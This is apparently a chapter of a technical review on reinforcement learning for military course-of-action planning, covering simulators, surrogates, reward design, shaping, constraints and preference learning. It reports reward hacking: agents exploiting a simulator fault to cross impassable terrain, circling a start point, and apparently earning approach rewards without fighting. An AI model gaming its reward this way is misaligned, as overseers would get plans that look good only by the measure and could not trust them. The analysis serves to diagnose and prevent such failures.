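At the US Army Research Laboratory, Goecks and colleagues looked for a simulator to train an "artificial commander" in, and found none that met all their requirements. They wanted an interface that let a program read the situation and send orders. Battles had to run faster than real time, with many in parallel and conditions that varied at random from one battle to the next. The simulator also had to model terrain, movement, visibility, communications and weapons well enough to resemble a military problem.

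Speed is the hardest feature to do without in a simulator used for reinforcement learning. The Army Research Laboratory's test scenario, TigerClaw, takes eight hours to play in real time. Narayanan, Vindiola and colleagues (2021) report in *First-Year Report of ARL Director's Strategic Initiative (FY20‒23)* that traditional military simulations run at 1 to 20 times real time. At 20 times, one battle takes 24 minutes. One of the laboratory's training runs used 212,000 battles on 39 parallel copies of a simulator, which would have taken about three months at that speed and about five years in real time.

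Running copies in parallel speeds up data collection, though not in full proportion to their number. In an early run, the laboratory used 75 copies to collect 482,000 battles in 36 hours. Narayanan and colleagues estimate that running the battles one at a time would take 78 days, so the 75 copies were about 52 times faster.

Random variation stops the agent from memorising one battle. If the enemy reserve always leaves by the same road at four in the morning, the agent can learn that schedule instead of tactics. The enemy's behaviour should vary too. Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues (2022), who work on planning software for the German army, point out that scripted enemy forces seldom behave quite as intended, so the simulation rarely produces a disruptive outcome. A plan tested only against such an enemy will look safer than it is.

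More realistic simulations run more slowly because the computer has to calculate every added detail at every step. Suppose a simulation checks which enemies can see each other. With 100 vehicles on each side, there are 10,000 pairs to check, but with ten companies on each side, there are only 100. The company version is much faster, but it can't represent a single tank spotting a ford from a hilltop.

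More detail doesn't make a simulation more realistic in every respect. A precise model of armour penetration will still mislead a staff if the simulated soldiers never get lost or refuse to advance. The differences between the simulation and what would happen in the field are often called the reality gap, and an army can measure only the parts of it for which it has field data.

### The main choices of simulator

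The laboratory built the TigerClaw scenario in two quite different simulators. Officers at Fort Benning had originally written it as a military exercise for a captains' course, with probable plans for both sides.

For the *StarCraft II* version, Goecks and colleagues altered the game's science-fiction units to roughly resemble real ones. Siege tanks became armour, Marines became infantry, and an aircraft called the Banshee became army aviation. Weapon ranges came from open sources and unit speeds from the operations order. The developers estimated how much damage each unit could do and absorb, and chose values that would keep the fight challenging for both sides. The casualty counts therefore partly reflect a decision to make the battle close. Most units also have only one weapon, while a real company has several.

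OpSim is a military decision-support tool made by Cole Engineering Services. It connects to US Army command software and already ranks Blue plans by casualties, equipment losses, ammunition and fuel. Its makers did not design it for machine learning, so the laboratory had to add an interface for the agent.

OneSAF (One Semi-Automated Forces), an established military simulation, offers more detail but runs more slowly than OpSim. Narayanan and colleagues describe *StarCraft II* as easier to learn and modify. The Swiss air-defence study used the commercial wargame *Command: Modern Operations*. Black and Darken (2024), of the US Naval Postgraduate School, report in a NATO symposium paper that the United States and many NATO partners use its earlier edition, *Command: Modern Air Naval Operations*.

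A military simulator may be faster than an adapted game. The laboratory ran 12,800 *StarCraft II* battles a day on 35 parallel copies, or one battle per copy about every four minutes. OpSim ran one about every half minute. The machines and the length of the battles may have differed, and the *StarCraft II* agent had to process images while the OpSim agent received only a list of numbers. Even so, the comparison weakens the case for adapting a game when a fast military simulator is available.

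### Pre-training on a surrogate

Developers can work around a slow simulator by using a surrogate, like the one Harradon and colleagues ran at about 10,000 times real time. To build one, developers first run the full simulation a few thousand times with varied orders and record what happens. They then train a network on these records to predict the next situation from the current one and the orders given. The policy does most of its practice in the surrogate and finishes with a smaller number of battles in the full simulation.

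Suppose training a policy takes 200,000 eight-hour battles, and an army has 40 computers that each run the full simulation at 20 times real time. Running every battle in the full simulation would take 83 days. Developers could instead use 5,000 full battles to build the surrogate, 195,000 surrogate battles to pre-train the policy, and another 5,000 full battles to finish training. The battles would then take a little over four days, including about four hours for the surrogate battles.

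Training may reward the policy for exploiting the surrogate's mistakes. If the recorded battles include few crossings at high water, the surrogate may predict that crossing a flooded ford causes no losses or delays, and the policy will learn to favor such crossings. Developers can limit this by regularly running the policy's preferred actions in the full simulation and adding the results to the surrogate's training data, much as DAgger adds an expert's answers. The last stage of training may be too short to correct errors the policy has learned, so the final test has to take place in the full simulation.

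Goecks and colleagues trained a separate agent in each of the laboratory's two versions of TigerClaw. The *StarCraft II* agent received 20 image layers and chose points on a screen, whereas the OpSim agent received 17 numbers and chose from 12 simple actions, such as "move forward" or "call for fire". Because the inputs and actions differ, a network can't simply start its training in one version and finish it in the other.

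### The Army Research Laboratory's results

In the *StarCraft II* experiment, 20 copies of the agent trained in parallel on 8,000 simulated battles against the game's built-in opponent. Goecks and colleagues then compared 100 test battles by the trained agent with ten by a human player. The agent earned slightly more reward on average and lost fewer Blue units. (Elsewhere they say their agents needed over 40 million training steps. At their rate that is about 64,000 battles, so the two figures may count different things.)

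The human baseline is weak because it comes from one person playing ten battles, and whether an agent is "as good as a human" depends a lot on who the human was and how many times that person played. The result also fits poorly with the same laboratory's later TigerClaw study, where ordinary RL agents lost 11 to 14 Blue units per battle and the person in the recorded demonstration lost about three. The human player, the opponent's settings or the training may have differed between the two studies.

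The OpSim experiment had a better baseline, a rule-based commander that military experts had written from doctrine. The RL agent lost 0.5 points for each friendly unit damaged and 1 for each destroyed, gained the same amounts for enemy units, and received a small penalty at every step for its distance from the goal. It trained for 44 hours. In 100 test battles, Blue losses averaged about 0.4 units with the RL agent and 4 with the rule-based commander. Red losses averaged 8.4 units with the RL agent and 5.4 with the rule-based commander.

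The agent did this by fighting only with its tank and mechanised infantry companies and keeping its vulnerable units out of contact. An officer could understand that plan and might well approve of it. But a real enemy might not leave the vulnerable units alone while the tanks fought, so the plan's value depends on how well OpSim models the enemy. The published comparison counts casualties but does not report how often each commander took the objective. Since training and testing used the same scenario, the agent may have learned a solution specific to TigerClaw more than tactics that would work elsewhere.

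In early experiments the agent also learned to exploit a fault in the simulator, which mistakenly let armoured units cross impassable terrain. According to Goecks and colleagues, such exploits often go unnoticed until someone closely examines what the trained policy does. They suggest using RL to find faults in simulators, which seems sensible, but it is unclear how many faults are harder to spot than this one. A simulated enemy that reacts slightly too slowly would distort the plans just as much, and nothing on the map would look odd.

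### What happens as the battle gets bigger

TigerClaw has a fixed size, so researchers can't use it to measure how an agent's performance changes as scenarios grow. Black and Darken (2024) tested this in *Localized Observation Abstraction Using Piecewise Linear Spatial Decay for Reinforcement Learning*, using a deliberately simple wargame called Atlatl. Their scenarios had random starting positions, one city to hold, and boards from 3 × 3 to 12 × 12 hexagons. Each side had at most n units on an n × n board.

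The number of possible situations grows very quickly with the size of the board. If units on the same side are interchangeable, three Blue and three Red units can be arranged on the smallest board in 1,680 ways. Twelve units on each side can be arranged on the largest board in more than 10³³ ways, without counting differences in unit strength or in who holds the city.

Black and Darken gave one kind of agent the whole board as input and the other a compressed view centred on the unit about to move. The compressed view showed the two nearest rings of hexagons exactly and merged everything further away into 24 directional sectors, with distant units counting for less. This keeps the input the same size on every board but loses information. For example, two half-strength units in the same sector can look exactly like one at full strength.

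Each agent trained for 10 million steps against a simple rule-based opponent and then played 100,000 games against it. The table gives average scores from Blue's point of view for some of the boards. In the "rule-based" row, the same script plays both sides.

| Blue player | 3 × 3 | 5 × 5 | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 | 12 × 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL, compressed view | 181 | 225 | 88 | −395 | −909 |
| RL, whole board | 32 | −489 | −654 | −886 | −1307 |
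| Rule-based | 50 | 124 | 125 | 131 | 129 |
| Random moves | −340 | −629 | −724 | −948 | −1365 |

The compressed view helped on every board, which surprised Black and Darken, who had expected the full view to work better on small boards. They suspect that agents generalise more easily when the moving unit is always at the centre. On boards of 6 × 6 and larger, the script did better as Blue than either kind of agent, and on boards of 7 × 7 and larger, both kinds lost to it on average. On the largest board, the agent with the full view was barely better than random.

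The training budget was the same for every board, but a game on the largest board has roughly sixteen times as many unit moves as one on the smallest, so the agent trained on far fewer games there. Black and Darken expect more training to move the crossover to larger boards, which is plausible, but this experiment didn't test it. The standard errors are small, at most 4 points, but they reflect only chance variation in the test games, not variation between training runs.

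The bridge attack, with three companies against two, is a small scenario by the table's standards if each company is one unit. If the staff wants each vehicle simulated separately, the scenario becomes larger than any in the table. Adding detail therefore slows the simulation and makes the problem harder for the agent to learn.

### Hierarchical reinforcement learning

Hierarchical RL, which the Swiss group used for air combat, is meant to limit this growth by splitting decisions between levels of command. Its basic unit is the option, an order that stays in force over many time steps. If the bridge battle lasts twelve hours in one-minute steps, an ordinary agent makes 720 decisions for each company. A battalion-level policy that gives each company a new task every hour makes only 12 per company, and a lower-level policy chooses the individual moves.

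In their NATO paper, Black and Darken add that an option such as a flanking attack can be reused in other scenarios, where an ordinary agent might have to learn it again. They also acknowledge the main theoretical weakness, which is that the best plan within the hierarchy may not be the best overall, since some good plans don't divide neatly into the tasks the designers chose.

In his doctoral dissertation, *Mastering the Digital Art of War*, Black (2024) tried a full hierarchy of commander, manager and operator levels, but reports that initial tests showed no improvement. He had more success with a hybrid in which an RL policy made the high-level decisions and scripted agents carried them out.

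Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues (2025), a team from Airbus and the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces, had a similar problem. In *Advancing Military Decision Support*, they found that their lower-level units struggled to obey the higher level while also making the best of their own tactical situation. For instance, a company ordered to pin the defenders from the front may earn more reward by staying out of range. The Swiss air-combat work got further with two learned levels, but its low-level policies had the narrower job of flying one aircraft. These results suggest that a hierarchy works better when the lower level is simple and reliable, though the evidence is thin because it comes from only a handful of projects.

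### The German study of battalion plans

After giving up on the strict hierarchy, Möbius and colleagues separated planning from execution. Their simulator, ReLeGSim, represents ground combat at battalion level, with companies as units. Agents first learn to take or hold an objective without any plan. Maps of where the agents tend to move and fight then indicate possible routes for candidate plans. An officer draws a plan on the screen, with attack arrows, positions and fire support, and an RL agent carries it out many times under varied starting conditions. The software records the mission's success rate, losses and duration.

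Training moved through 14 levels of difficulty, from one attacker facing no defenders to seven units on each side, and took 12 days with one high-end graphics card and 60 processors. To speed up the early stages, the team alternated RL with periods in which the learning agent copied established tactics from rule-based agents. This combines imitation with RL when no officers' records are available, but the demonstrations are only as good as the rules that produce them.

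The hardest part was getting the agent to follow the plan. Möbius and colleagues first gave it small rewards for staying near its assigned route and penalised it for straying. The reward function grew to over 200 lines of code, and the agent still pursued other rewards at the plan's expense. They then blocked every action that didn't fit the plan, using the same technique that stops an agent from making impossible moves. They report that this worked better, but give no figures for the comparison.

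Strict obedience has a clear advantage for comparing plans, because the results reflect the plan the officer drew and not changes the agent made. But it can also make a plan look worse than it is. A real company commander who saw an ambush ahead would leave the route for a few hundred metres, while the agent is blocked from doing so. Möbius and colleagues recognise this drawback.

The scores also depend on the agent's skill. If it has learned frontal attacks thoroughly and flanking attacks badly, the road plan will beat the ford plan for reasons unrelated to the river. Running each plan with several separately trained agents would help reveal this.

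The German system also includes a surrogate, but uses it to estimate a plan's results while the officer is still drawing it, rather than for pre-training. Obvious problems show up at once, and the full set of simulated battles runs afterwards. This seems safer, since an error in the quick estimate can waste the officer's time but doesn't shape the agent's behaviour. The team says it has yet to find out how well the agents cope with situations they haven't trained on, and the published results all come from ReLeGSim itself.

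### The argument from games

Much of the enthusiasm for these systems rests on an argument that people seldom spell out:

1. Learning methods of this kind have mastered very hard strategy games.
2. Choosing a course of action is a problem of the same kind.
3. So these methods will choose courses of action well.

Narayanan and colleagues make the cautious claim that success at games is "suggestive evidence" that AI could discover sound tactics. Black and Darken report that the Chinese military went further, seeing AlphaGo's defeat of the Go champion Lee Sedol, together with AI's success at poker, as proof that AI could be applied to wargaming. Chinese developers have since built AlphaWar, a wargaming system inspired by AlphaStar, and Mozi, a simulation modelled on *Command* that is also used to train AI agents. Black and Darken's account relies on other people's research, and their paper urges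 more American spending, so the account is better evidence of China's interest than of how well its systems work.

Reinforcement learning can master a complex game, but it may need a great deal of computing to do so. Goecks and colleagues recount that OpenAI's program for the computer game *Dota 2* beat the world champions after ten months of training on thousands of graphics processors. Black and Darken used far less computing, and even the better of their two kinds of agent lost on average to a simple script on a board of 49 hexagons. An army that has only a few days of computing for each new scenario shouldn't expect results like those from *Dota 2*.

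The second premise is much weaker. The RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, examined it for the Air Force in *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control* (Walsh, Menthe and colleagues, 2021). The study compared ten games, including Go, bridge and *StarCraft II*, with ten command-and-control processes, such as preparing intelligence on a battlefield and assessing an operation. It found that the military processes differ greatly from many of the games on which developers test AI.

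They rated each problem on ten characteristics, which Walsh and colleagues define in a second volume. Two are how quickly people must plan and act, and how soon changing circumstances make old lessons useless. The others are the problem's difficulty, whether it can be broken into parts, the availability of data, clutter in the environment, the clarity of the goals, chance in the results of actions, missing information, and the risks and benefits at stake.

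The games differ a good deal on this list. Go has no hidden information or randomness, so it is a poor match for the bridge attack. *StarCraft II* is closer because it hides much of the map and requires quick decisions. But both games have a clear goal and fixed rules, whereas the battalion commander has to decide how many casualties the bridge is worth, and the enemy may use a new type of drone.

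The availability of data is probably the most important difference. AlphaStar practised in the same program in which it later competed, so there was no reality gap, and it could use any weakness it found in the game's rules against a human opponent. When the OpSim agent finds a weakness in the simulator, such as tanks being able to cross terrain that is impassable in reality, the discovery is worthless to a commander. Goecks and colleagues, summarising the RAND work, likewise attribute most of the difference to the fixed, well-defined rules of games, which AI agents regularly exploit.

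Walsh and colleagues conclude that command and control needs AI systems that differ from those optimised for games, particularly in being more robust, and that no single method will work for all its problems. Their case study of planning air attacks compared two methods that don't learn, an exact optimisation program and a quick rule of thumb. Learning systems have improved greatly since this work was done in 2019 and 2020, but better algorithms don't make goals clearer or provide data about wars that haven't happened.

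So the argument from games does not prove its conclusion, though the conclusion could still be true. The OpSim and German experiments are more direct evidence for it than victories at Go, but they support the narrower claim that RL can effectively find or carry out plans inside a particular simulation.

### Comparing plans without predicting battles

Defenders of simulation reasonably reply that a model can help a staff compare plans without predicting the battle. Staffs already accept this about manual wargames. Black and Darken state that wargames neither predict nor fully reproduce reality, and value them for the insight they give into decisions.

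A simulation can rank plans correctly despite poor forecasts if its errors affect all the plans alike. Suppose the ford plan wins 62% of simulated battles and the helicopter plan wins 58%, but the simulation overstates both figures by 10 points because its enemy shoots less accurately than a real one would. The true figures are 52% and 48%, so the ford plan is still the better choice.

The comparison between plans fails when an error affects one plan more than another. If the simulation leaves out the river's current, and the current would lower the ford plan's figure by 8 points, the ford plan's true figure is 54%, below the helicopter plan's 58%. The commander would choose the wrong plan, even though the simulation is more accurate overall than in the first case. The optimiser's curse makes this problem worse in a search through many candidate plans.

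A staff can look for these errors without knowing the true figures. It can list the assumptions that affect only one plan, such as the speed of the crossing or the number of enemy air-defence missiles, vary each within a believable range, and rank the plans again. If the ford plan stays ahead even when the crossing takes twice as long, leaving out the current probably doesn't matter much. If a ten-minute delay puts it behind, the staff should have the current measured.

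Simulated battles can also help without producing a ranking. If a plan keeps failing at the same road junction in the German software, an officer can check on the map whether the junction is exposed. The exact failure rate hardly matters, because the officer can judge the weakness directly.

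## Reward: turning the commander's intent into a number

A combat simulation calculates what happens in a battle, but an RL agent also needs a measure of how good the outcome was. Commanders describe a good outcome in their intent, a short statement of what the operation must achieve, why, and what condition the force should be in afterwards. For the bridge, the intent might be to take it intact by morning, keep losses low, spare the village on the far bank, and be ready to advance again the next day. A company commander can act on that statement, but an RL algorithm needs it converted to a single number, because each update uses that number to make an action more or less likely. If one simulated battle ends with fewer casualties and another ends sooner, the algorithm needs a rule for deciding which to reinforce.

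Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, divide the designer's job into two steps: measuring every attribute that matters, and combining the measurements into one number. The second step sets the trade-offs between attributes. With +100 for the bridge and −1 per casualty, the undiscounted returns were 80 for the ford plan and 78 for the helicopter plan. Suppose the designers also subtract h points per hour. The ford plan takes 12 hours and the helicopter plan takes 5, so the helicopter plan scores higher once h exceeds 2/7. The choice therefore depends on whether the commander would accept one more casualty to save three and a half hours, which the designers may not have asked.

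The weight on civilian harm can change the ranking in the same way. With h at 1, the helicopter plan leads by 73 to 68. If it would also kill three villagers on average, the ford plan regains the lead only if the reward subtracts more than 1.67 points per civilian death, the equivalent of 1.67 friendly casualties. Leaving civilians out of the reward gives their deaths a weight of zero. The reward must also account for later operations, because the simulated battle ends at the bridge and the agent otherwise has no reason to save fuel or ammunition for the next day.

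In the US Army's TigerClaw scenario, Goecks and colleagues counted each crossing, retreat and destroyed unit as 10 points for or against the Blue force. A Blue unit that crosses and is then destroyed therefore leaves the score unchanged, and losing six units to destroy seven raises it. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control* (2024) used the same values for destroyed units on a second map but left out the terrain points, to encourage the Blue force to defend.

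*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, by Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, discusses multi-objective RL, which keeps a separate reward for each objective. Developers can train several policies with different weights on the objectives and show the commander what each policy achieves. Somebody still has to make the trade-off, but the commander can make it after seeing the results.

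### The AGAMOTTO experiment

Matthew Corbett of the US Army Cyber Institute designed a reward for one tactical task in *AGAMOTTO*, a prototype for small-unit leaders, who often have only a few hours to plan and no staff to help them. The system is part of the Army's programme to modernise its command software. It takes the leader's plan from the Tactical Assault Kit, a widely used map application, and recreates the situation in a simulator called RIDE. In one mode it runs the leader's plan, and in the other an RL agent searches for a better one.

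The simulation mode worked for a single squad following a set route, which can help a leader estimate movement times. But the simulated soldiers couldn't take cover inside buildings, call for artillery or send scouts ahead.

For the second mode, Corbett chose an "attack to destroy", in which a squad of about ten soldiers has to eliminate an enemy squad of similar size. The setting was Razish, a mock village at the Army's National Training Center in California. Neither side had vehicles, artillery or aircraft. These were the rewards:

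| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Enemy squad destroyed (battle ends) | +5 |
| Friendly squad destroyed (battle ends) | −5 |
| Each enemy soldier killed | +0.45 |
| Each friendly soldier killed | −0.50 |
| Each decision that brings the squad closer to the enemy | +0.002 |
| Each decision that takes it farther away | −0.0008 |
| Each collision with an obstacle | −0.002 |
| 5,000 steps without a result (battle ends) | 0 |

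Results had to be ready within six hours, roughly the planning time of a squad or platoon, on one desktop computer costing $4,000 to $5,000. Early attempts took more than eight hours. The simulator then ran at 50 times normal speed, and Corbett trained five variants. The baseline used Soft Actor-Critic, an RL algorithm that encourages varied actions, with a small curiosity bonus for exploring, and each of the other four variants changed one thing about this setup.

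| Variant | Average reward | Minutes | Enemy kills per battle | Friendly losses per battle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.75 | 229 | 0 | 0 |
| No curiosity bonus | 8.20 | 155 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower learning rate | 1.77 | 209 | 0 | 1 |
| Shorter horizon | 8.66 | 212 | 0 | 0 |
| No rewards for individual deaths | 2.04 | 211 | 1 | 0.5 |

All five variants met the time limit, but none fought well enough to count as a success. The variant with the highest average reward had no kills. The only variant with any kills ranked fourth, and would still have ranked fourth if its score had included the individual deaths. The results include no measure of spread across repeated runs, so small differences between variants may be due to chance.

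Corbett concludes that pure RL is unlikely to be enough to produce squad plans in the time available. He attributes the failure to early convergence on a local optimum, a policy that is better than small variations of itself but not the best overall. His untested proposal is to start from the leader's own plan, using GAIL or AWAC, the two methods described earlier that learn from expert examples.

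### What the AGAMOTTO rewards encourage

The reward table suggests a further explanation. The calculations below are simple arithmetic on the published values, and Corbett's paper does not contain them.

A step towards the enemy earns 0.002 and a step back loses 0.0008, so the pair earns 0.0012. Over 5,000 decisions, a squad would earn 3 points by moving back and forth, or 10 by moving closer every time. Destroying all ten enemy soldiers earns 5 + 10 × 0.45 = 9.5. A squad that advanced for 500 decisions and then won without loss would finish with 10.5, but two friendly deaths would reduce that to 9.5, less than the 10 points for advancing throughout the battle without firing. The table also lists no penalty for running out of time, and it omits the small penalty for every step that Corbett mentions as a way to favour quick attacks.

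The baseline squad had no kills and no losses. If the table is complete, its 7.75 points can only have come from moving closer, which would take at least 3,875 decisions. The curiosity bonus can't explain the score, since the variant without it scored higher. But the squad may have made a decision only once every few steps, as is common in simulators. With one decision every five steps, moving closer could earn at most 2 points, and most of the 7.75 would have to come from a source that the table doesn't show.

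Knox and colleagues test such rewards by finding the chance of success at which a gamble and a safe alternative have the same expected reward. For the squad, a clean win is worth 9.5 and the loss of all ten soldiers with no enemy killed is worth −10, ignoring movement. Under this reward, a squad that could otherwise earn nothing should attack if its chance of winning is above 51%, but one that can earn 7.75 without fighting should attack only above 91%. Few commanders who had ordered the destruction of an enemy squad would choose a threshold that high.

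Such mistakes are common outside the military too. Knox and colleagues could apply a simpler version of the test to nine published rewards for self-driving cars, and seven of them gave a higher score to a car that crashes halfway to its destination than to one that stays parked. In all eight cases where researchers described how they designed their rewards, they had used trial and error.

The reward arithmetic is consistent with Corbett's explanation. With the table's rewards and no discounting, the best policy is to creep forward until the last moment and then destroy the enemy, which earns nearly 19.5 points, so a standoff is only a local optimum. Training used a discount factor of 0.99, which limits the total value of approaching to 0.2 and makes a certain win more attractive than an endless advance. But if that factor applies at every decision, a clean win 1,000 decisions away is worth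 only about 0.0004, a fifth of the reward for one step forward. The agent would then have had little reason to learn to fight until it was already close.

The agent's limited information may also have contributed. It received only its own coordinates and those of the objective, so it couldn't observe how many soldiers it had left or whether a wall stood in the way.

Replaying the trained squads' routes and listing how much reward came from each source would help distinguish between these explanations. *BVR Sim* (2026), an air-combat simulator for RL, reports each term of its reward separately for this kind of diagnosis. If approach rewards dominate, starting from the leader's plan may not be enough, because AWAC would still use the same table to decide which of the leader's actions to copy.

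Penalizing inaction is an obvious fix, but it also sets a trade-off between inaction and losses. *Two-Bridge* (Panda, Ambadkar et al., 2026) describes a *StarCraft II* test in which units can either capture a beacon or destroy the enemy. The agent gets 25 points for capturing the beacon and 10 for winning the fight, and loses 10 if all its units die and 15 if time runs out. The time penalty discourages stalling, but it also makes losing every unit preferable to doing nothing. That is acceptable in a benchmark but would be a disastrous instruction for a real battalion.

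### Potential-based shaping

The reward for moving closer is an example of reward shaping, in which designers add small rewards for intermediate steps because an untrained agent rarely reaches the real goal. Its main danger, which designers have known about for decades, is reward hacking, where the agent earns a high reward by doing something the designers didn't want. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated cyclist to reach a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

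Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that doesn't change which policies are optimal. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to each step the reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For the squad, the potential could be −0.002 times its distance from the enemy, measured in steps. Without discounting, the squad earns 0.002 for each step toward the enemy and loses 0.002 for each step away. Moving back and forth therefore earns nothing overall, and reaching the enemy from 100 steps away earns 0.2 in total, however long it takes.

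The intermediate potentials cancel over a whole battle of T steps, so the return becomes, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) states it,

G′ = G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy, but the final potential has to be zero, or the shaping can favour some endings over others. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) emphasises this condition. In AGAMOTTO, the condition would also apply to battles that run out of time.

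Because of discounting, a squad can earn a positive reward at every step without moving. With γ at 0.99, a squad standing still 100 steps from the enemy receives 0.99 × (−0.2) + 0.2 = 0.002 per step. The discounted sum of standing still forever is 0.2, the same as the squad would get for walking straight to the enemy, so standing still is not another loophole. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about loops, where single steps may earn positive rewards but no policy can raise its total return by going round.

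The proof is short. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the work of Ng and colleagues, starts from the equation for the best possible action values:

Q*(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q*(s′, b)], with the maximum over the next actions b

Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and rearranging the right-hand side, gives

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r + F(s, s′) + γ max (Q*(s′, b) − Φ(s′))]

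This is the same equation for the shaped reward, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. Shaping subtracts the same amount, Φ(s), from the value of every action in a situation, so the best action stays the best. But the potential can differ between situations. If a planner simulates two plans for three hours and scores the resulting situations with a value network trained on shaped rewards, it has to add each situation's potential back to its score before ranking them.

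Potentials can also represent the stages of a plan. Klassen describes a task with five goals to reach in order, where the potential is −(5 − n − 0.5)/5 × t, with n the number of goals reached and t an estimate of the steps that the whole task needs. If the ford attack has five stages and the agent loses 1 point per hour for 12 hours, the potential starts at −10.8 and rises by 2.4 with each stage. If the enemy retakes the far bank, the agent loses the 2.4 points it gained there, so it can't gain extra points by capturing the same ground twice.

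*Intent-Context Synergy Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous UAV Decision-Making in Air Combat* (2026) describes its reward for approaching a target as potential-based, but the formula leaves out the discount factor γ. Retreating loses as much reward as approaching gains, so going back and forth earns almost nothing, but the exact guarantee of potential-based shaping no longer applies when rewards are discounted. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) has one reward that gives credit only for progress beyond the best point already reached. This prevents repeated credit for the same progress, but the paper states that it doesn't assume its shaping leaves the best policy unchanged.

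Potential-based shaping can't fix a flawed underlying reward. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that it has the same effect on learning as starting with different estimates of the action values. It guides what the learner tries first, and poor guidance can slow learning. In AGAMOTTO, correct shaping would remove the gain from a standoff, but a squad with an even chance of a clean win or total loss would still average −0.25 by attacking, so it would do better to stay away. The reward would also still have no term for civilians or buildings, although the battle takes place in a village.

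### Hard limits and penalties

A large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh a penalty. If the reward subtracts 5 points for each house destroyed and 1 point for each casualty, a plan that destroys four houses to prevent 21 casualties scores one point higher than a plan that does neither. That trade may be reasonable for an empty barn, but a penalty is the wrong form for a rule that the commander has no authority to trade away, such as the ban on attacking a hospital that is being used only as a hospital.

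Constrained RL keeps such rules out of the sum. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) defines each constraint by its own cost function and an upper bound on the accumulated cost. The agent maximises its return among the policies that stay within every bound. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a constraint hard if the bound equals the lowest achievable cost, usually zero, and soft if the bound is higher.

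A large penalty doesn't always give the same result as a limit. Suppose three versions of the bridge attack have returns of 90, 60 and 50 and destroy 10, 4 and 0 houses, respectively. With a limit of five houses, the second version is the best one permitted. But no penalty per house gives it the highest score, because it beats the first version only if the penalty is more than 5 points and the third only if the penalty is less than 2.5.

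Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove a similar result for deep learning in general and add two practical objections to penalties. First, finding a suitable penalty takes trial and error. In their example, on the size of a neural network, it took seven full training runs, while a constrained method can need only one. Second, penalties make accountability harder, because lowering one from 6 to 4 can pass for routine tuning, whereas raising the limit from five houses to eight is a visible decision that somebody can challenge.

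One constrained method adjusts the price during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(cost − limit))

The engineers choose the limit, and the algorithm searches for the penalty weight λ that enforces it. If the limit is five houses and η is 0.1, a policy that destroys ten raises λ by 0.5, and one that destroys three lowers it by 0.2.

The limit usually applies to the average, though, which is a serious weakness here because a commander carries out only one attack and the limit has to hold for each plan. A policy that chose at random between the first and third versions of the attack, with equal probability, would destroy five houses on average and earn an average return of 70. It would satisfy the constraint and beat the second version, yet half of its attacks would destroy ten houses. Ramirez and colleagues also concede that constrained problems can be hard to solve and that a policy that stays within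 the limit in training may exceed it on new data.

Blocking forbidden actions, as the German battalion planner does with moves that depart from the officer's plan, is safer than penalising them when the rule is simple enough. Software can refuse to fire on marked coordinates, but this doesn't protect civilians whose location isn't marked. The commander must still judge whether the expected civilian harm from a particular attack would be excessive, because no fixed list can settle that. Penalties work well for time, fuel and most equipment losses, which are ordinary trade-offs.

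### Learning the reward from commanders

Officers may struggle to say how many casualties an hour is worth, but they can often say which of two outcomes they prefer. Knox and colleagues make the same observation about people judging car journeys. Preference learning uses such answers to estimate the reward. A common model sets the probability that a commander prefers battle A to battle B at

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp[R(B) − R(A)])

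where R is the total reward that the model assigns to a battle. If commanders choose A three times out of four, training pushes the difference R(A) − R(B) towards 1.1.

The staff can estimate how a commander weighs time against casualties by asking the commander to choose between outcomes. Suppose the commander prefers taking the bridge in 5 hours with 22 casualties to taking it in 12 hours with 20. If the reward subtracts a fixed penalty for each hour and each casualty, an hour is worth at least 0.29 casualties to that commander. If the same commander would rather take 12 hours and 20 casualties than 5 hours and 30, an hour is worth at most 1.43. The staff can discuss this range and narrow it with further questions.

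Comparisons rarely determine the whole reward. If the village is untouched in every battle shown to the officers, their answers contain no information about how much a civilian death should count against a course of action, and the model's structure will determine that weight instead. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) discusses how combining different kinds of data can reduce such ambiguity. Officers' past decisions and the limits they have never crossed might help. The survey of inverse constrained RL covers methods for inferring constraints from this kind of behaviour.

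A learned reward is also open to reward hacking because, as with value networks, a search will favour unusual plans that the model overrates. Developers can show the agent's highest-scoring plans to the officers and retrain the model on their answers, but a squad leader with six hours doesn't have time for this.

Preferences also depend on the mission. A commander told that the division must cross by midnight may accept five casualties to save an hour, even if the model learned a different trade-off from last month's answers.

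## How machine-made plans have fared in military trials

People usually judge the plans in military trials, whereas a reward function scores every plan in a simulation. Officials tend to publish viability, the share of plans that make tactical sense and that a force could carry out.

A viability figure depends on the test, the judge, and whether the judge knows which plans came from a machine. One judge might fail the helicopter plan for the bridge because fog will ground the aircraft, while another might pass it because the aircraft have the range and the troops fit inside. A judge who knows that software wrote a plan may look harder for mistakes, or may trust it more than an officer's plan. Blind judging avoids this problem, and the test of CADET, the hand-coded planner, showed that it isn't hard to arrange.

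Viability is also an easy standard to meet. The road, ford and helicopter plans could all be viable, and the commander would still have to choose one. A tool could score 100% by producing only cautious, ordinary plans, and the score wouldn't measure whether the tool ranked the best plan first.

### The DASH experiments

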